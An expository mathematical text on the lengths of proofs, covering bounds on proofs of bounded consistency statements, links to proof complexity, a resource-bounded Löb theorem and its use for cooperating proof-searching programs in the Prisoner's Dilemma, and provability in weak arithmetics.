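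Parikh also studied theories that are inconsistent but have no contradiction short enough for anyone to write down. Pudlák's version adds a new predicate I to arithmetic, with axioms stating that I holds of 0, that it holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, and that it fails for the number given by an exponential tower of 2^100 twos. One can derive a contradiction by proving that I holds of each number in turn, up to that one. Shorter proofs exist, but removing the cuts from a proof of length n gives a proof of length at most a tower of about n twos, and a cut-free proof must go through the numbers one at a time. So any proof of a contradiction has length at least on the order of 2^100.

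### Consistency up to length n

Let Con(T, n) be the sentence "no T-proof of 0 = 1 has length at most n". If T is consistent, it can prove each of these sentences by checking every candidate proof of length at most n, but the number of candidates is exponential in n. How much shorter can a T-proof of Con(T, n) be?

Harvey Friedman, in an unpublished manuscript of 1979, and Pudlák in 1986 showed that they cannot be much shorter than n. For some ε > 0, every T-proof of Con(T, n) has more than n^ε symbols. This holds if T's axioms form a set in NP, meaning that a short certificate can confirm that a formula is an axiom. The proof follows that of the second incompleteness theorem:

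1. Let Dₙ be equivalent in T to "Dₙ has no proof of length at most n". As with Gₙ, a consistent T has no such proof.
2. If there were one, T could verify it in a number of symbols polynomial in n, because checking a proof is a fast computation. T would then have a proof of 0 = 1 of length at most q(n), for some polynomial q.
3. T can formalize step 2, so it proves Con(T, q(n)) → Dₙ. For a particular n, this takes a number of symbols polynomial in log n.
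4. A proof of Con(T, q(n)) therefore gives a proof of Dₙ that is only slightly longer. As the latter has more than n symbols, the former must have nearly n.

If q has degree d, a proof of Con(T, m) needs about m^(1/d) symbols. Pudlák later improved the bound to about n/(log n)² for a calculus with a rule for naming an object once its existence has been proved. Friedman was more interested in actual numbers for systems close to mathematical practice. In *Goedel's Second*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, he calls the state of that project "rather unclear".

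A polynomial upper bound also holds, and its proof uses partial truth definitions, as Mostowski's argument does. The truth definition for formulas of depth at most n and the proofs of its basic properties have size polynomial in n. T then proves that every line of a proof of length at most 0 is true, then does the same for each length up to n, so 0 = 1 cannot be one of those lines. Pudlák proved this bound for PA, for ZF and for finitely axiomatized theories that can code sequences of their objects. For the last group he reduced it to a constant multiple of n. Grobner observes that these short proofs already contain the selector for the consistency schema, with a bound on its output.

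The lower bound leads to a stronger form of the second incompleteness theorem. Let I be a cut, a definable initial segment of the numbers closed under successor. For each n, T can prove that n lies in I with about (log n)² symbols, by building n up from its binary digits. If T proved that Con(T, x) holds for every x in I, it would therefore prove Con(T, n) in about (log n)² symbols, contradicting the lower bound. So for every cut I, it is consistent with T that 0 = 1 has a proof whose length lies in I.

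### Stronger theories and propositional proofs

For a theory S and a different theory T, the sentences Con(T, n) may have short proofs in S. If S proves Con(T), each has a proof of only about log n symbols. The difficult case is when T is stronger than S, for instance when T proves Con(S). Pudlák conjectured that S then has no proofs of these sentences with length polynomial in n.

S can have polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n) even when T proves something that S does not. *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, a 2018 message to the same mailing list, reports that Pavel Hrubeš used a Rosser-style construction to find an example in which T is a proper extension of S. In a more natural example, S is PA and T is PA plus a "slow" consistency statement, which asserts the consistency of IΣₓ only for those x at which a certain extremely fast-growing function is defined. The message calls the main question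 "wide open".

The question matters for proof complexity, which studies the lengths of proofs in propositional logic. A propositional proof system is any method of proof whose proofs a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is optimal if its proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. For each n, one can write Con(T, n) as a tautology of polynomial size expressing that no string of length n is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Jan Krajíček and Pudlák used this translation in 1989 to prove that an optimal system exists if and only if some consistent, finitely axiomatized theory S has polynomial-length proofs of Con(T, n) for every consistent, finitely axiomatized T.

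Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved that some proof system has polynomial-size proofs of all tautologies exactly when NP = coNP. Such a system would be optimal. A proof that no S can do this for every T, which would strengthen the second incompleteness theorem, would therefore also show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP.

### The bounded Löb theorem

A bounded version of Löb's theorem has to keep track of the length of every proof it mentions. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, proves such a theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Write □{m}A for "A has a T-proof of length at most m" and lg for the logarithm to base 2. Let A(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be an increasing computable function. In the form in which Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative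 institution designs*, use the theorem, it states:

if T ⊢ □{f(k)}A(k) → A(k) for all k above some k₁, then T ⊢ A(k) for all k above some k₂, provided that f(k) ≻ O(lg k).

In both lines, T proves a single general statement about all these k. The growth condition means that f(k) eventually exceeds M·lg k for every constant M, as in Critch's preprint, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The 2022 paper defines ≻ with "some" constant instead of "every", which makes the theorem false. For a counterexample, let A(k) be k ≠ k. Any proof of A(k) must contain the numeral for k, whose length is at least some small multiple of lg k. If f(k) is an even smaller multiple of lg k, T proves that A(k) has no proof of length f(k), so the hypothesis holds trivially, but the conclusion is absurd.

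This form of the theorem assumes that, for some constant e, every proof of length m can be verified by another proof of length at most e·m. Critch's general theorem allows the verifying proof to have length up to e(m), where e is any increasing computable function, and f must then outgrow e(M·lg k) for every M.

Each derivability condition now has a price, where c is a constant large enough for all the overheads:

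- **D1:** If T proves C(k) for all k by one general proof, each instance has a proof of length at most c·lg k, because one only has to write out the number k a few times.
- **D2:** From proofs of C → D and C with lengths m and n, one gets a proof of D of length at most m + n + c·lg k.
- **D3:** If C has a proof of length at most m, then □{m}C has a proof of length at most e·m + c·lg k.

The proof gives the sentence from Löb's argument a budget of its own. Let g(k) be f(k)/(2e + 2), rounded down, and let B(k) be a formula for which T proves, for all k,

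B(k) ↔ (□{g(k)}B(k) → A(k)).

Now reason in T, and suppose that □{g(k)}B(k). The account then runs as follows, with g short for g(k):

| Sentence with a proof | Length at most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B(k) | g | supposition |
| B(k) → (□{g}B(k) → A(k)) | c·lg k | fixed point, D1 |
| □{g}B(k) → A(k) | g + 2c·lg k | D2 |
| □{g}B(k) | e·g + c·lg k | D3 |
| A(k) | (e + 1)·g + 4c·lg k | D2 |

By the choice of g, the term (e + 1)·g is at most half of f(k). For large k, 4c·lg k is less than the other half, because f outgrows every multiple of lg k. So A(k) has a proof within the budget f(k), and the hypothesis gives A(k). This shows that □{g(k)}B(k) → A(k) for all large k, which is B(k). T has now proved B(k) by one general argument, so by D1 each instance has a proof of length at most c′·lg k, for some new constant c′. For large k this is less than g(k), so □{g(k)}B(k) holds, and A(k) follows.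 (T has to be able to calculate f and verify these inequalities cheaply, which is no problem for functions like k/2.)

The argument can fail in two places if the budget is small. For example, if f(k) is only 3·lg k, the proof of A(k) in the last row may be too long for the hypothesis to apply. The general proof of B(k) may also exceed the budget g(k), in which case the implication cannot be applied.

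### Two programs with a proof budget

The theorem shows what happens when two programs with limited time try to predict each other. FairBot, the Prisoner's Dilemma program discussed earlier with Löb's theorem, had no limit on its proof search. Critch and colleagues call the version with a limit DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". It reads its opponent's source code and checks every string of at most k characters. It cooperates if one of them is a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

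When DUPOC(k) plays against a copy of itself, each program seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on without end. Around 95% of the about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty asked at several talks guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect.

Let A(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". By the definition of the program, T proves □{k}A(k) → A(k) for all k. The function f(k) = k outgrows every multiple of lg k, so T proves A(k) for all large k, and the copies cooperate. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to k adds only about lg k characters, so the proof of A(k) fits into the budget. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on Critch's blog, explains that he could not simply cite Pudlák's earlier bounds because the sentences about these programs themselves refer to the length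 of the proofs that the programs look for.

The same argument applies to CUPOD(k), "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", which looks more cooperative because it defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If A(k) is "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy", T again proves □{k}A(k) → A(k), so both copies defect for large k.

Two different programs can also cooperate. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Adding a few characters to a proof that CIMCIC(k) and DUPOC(k) both cooperate gives the proof each program is searching for. The theorem with f(k) = k/2 leaves room for those characters, so the programs cooperate when k is large. This is more robust than an earlier proposal by Moshe Tennenholtz, in which a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself and would defect over a trivial difference in the code.

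Mihály Bárász and co-authors had worked out the unbounded version in 2014. Their programs can search through all proofs, so no real computer could run them, but GL describes them exactly. Each program becomes a modal equation, which can be solved with the fixed-point theorem. If x and y stand for "DUPOC cooperates" and "CUPOD cooperates" in the unbounded version, then x ↔ □y and y ↔ ¬□¬x, so x ↔ □◇x. Since GL proves □◇x → □⊥, x is equivalent to □⊥ and y to ¬□⊥. If T is consistent, DUPOC therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates. A program by one of the co-authors computes such outcomes in tournaments between dozens of agents.

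For the bounded programs, Critch and colleagues could only conjecture the same outcome. The bounds on consistency proofs help to explain why. A proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates shows that no proof of length k establishes DUPOC(k)'s defection, and therefore that T has no proof of a contradiction in slightly less than k characters. T can prove this bounded statement, although it cannot prove the unbounded version. The known lower bounds on the length of such a proof, n^ε and n/(log n)², are both below n, so they do not exclude a proof within DUPOC(k)'s length limit.

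The unbounded theory also includes PrudentBot, a program that uses an additional search to avoid cooperating with opponents that cooperate unconditionally. In 2022, Critch and colleagues also left open whether PrudentBot has a bounded version. They asked, too, for a bounded analogue of GL that would track the length of the proof that each box stands for.

### Is the bounded version practical?

Trying all strings up to length k takes time exponential in k. Caspar Oesterheld therefore considers proof search too slow and has the programs simulate each other instead. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works when the programs' designers anticipated each other. Against an unfamiliar opponent, or one that defects, the program still has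 to search. The theorem also does not specify how large k must be.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that the threshold k₂ might be a non-standard number, in which case the theorem would not apply to programs that can run. This would be a serious problem if T only proved that some threshold exists. But in Critch's theorem the threshold is a standard number fixed outside T, and T proves a sentence that contains its numeral.

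A more damaging objection is that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is, according to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, very sensitive to the strength of the theories that the participants use as T. Two programs may search for proofs in different theories, both trusted by both designers, and still fail to cooperate, because a proof in one theory need not be a proof in the other. Each DUPOC program must be able to verify what follows when the other finds a proof, and Löb's theorem makes it hard to prove that the other's theory is trustworthy.

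### Arithmetic without exponentiation

The proof of the bounded theorem assumed that the formal verification of a proof is only e times as long as the proof itself. In very weak theories, whether D3 holds at all depends on a similar question about length, because the theory has to prove that the longer proof has a code.

The theory IΔ0 is IΔ0+EXP without the axiom that 2^x exists for every x. If a function grows faster than every polynomial, IΔ0 cannot prove that it has a value for every input. This makes IΔ0 too weak to handle syntax, because substituting one formula into another can turn n symbols into n², and if the original has code x, the result has code about x^(log x). The axiom Ω1 states that x^(log x) exists for every x. IΔ0+Ω1 is still far weaker than IΔ0+EXP, for which Solovay's first theorem holds.

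Samuel Buss's theory S¹₂ has the same rate of growth but even less induction. It allows induction only for properties that a short certificate can confirm, and each induction step goes from x/2, rounded down, to x. Reaching x from 0 therefore takes only about log x steps, which ties the theory closely to polynomial-time computation.

The standard Prov satisfies all three derivability conditions in S¹₂, so the second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem hold there. D3 holds because checking a proof takes a number of steps polynomial in its length, so the record of the check is short enough for S¹₂ to prove that it has a code. But this argument does not extend to all Σ1 sentences. If a sentence has the form "some p passes a test, and no q smaller than p does", the record must cover every q below p. The number of cases is exponential in the length of p, and S¹₂ cannot prove that a record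 of that length exists. Whether S¹₂ nevertheless proves S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S was still open in September 2026, according to Saitou and Noguchi.

Theories without exponentiation cannot prove the cut-elimination theorem, as Pudlák notes, because removing the cuts from a proof can lengthen it by more than any fixed number of exponentials. For these theories, the statement that no cut-free proof ends in a contradiction is therefore different from Con(T).

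The provability logic of IΔ0+Ω1 contains GL, since the axioms and rules of GL need only D1, D2 and D3. Solovay's proof of the converse does not carry over, because it needs S → □S for sentences that compare proofs, such as "¬Sᵢ has a smaller proof than ¬Sⱼ". Rineke Verbrugge showed that if NP ≠ coNP, IΔ0+Ω1 does not prove the general form of this principle for such comparisons, in which the two formulas are variables. In 1993, she and Alessandro Berarducci found upper bounds for the logic by constructing arithmetical counterparts for some classes of Kripke frames, but they did not determine whether the logic is GL.

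If S¹₂ proves S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S, then Solovay's method also works for IΔ0+Ω1, and GL is the provability logic of that theory. Showing that the principle fails would leave the question open, because a different construction might still refute every formula that GL does not prove.
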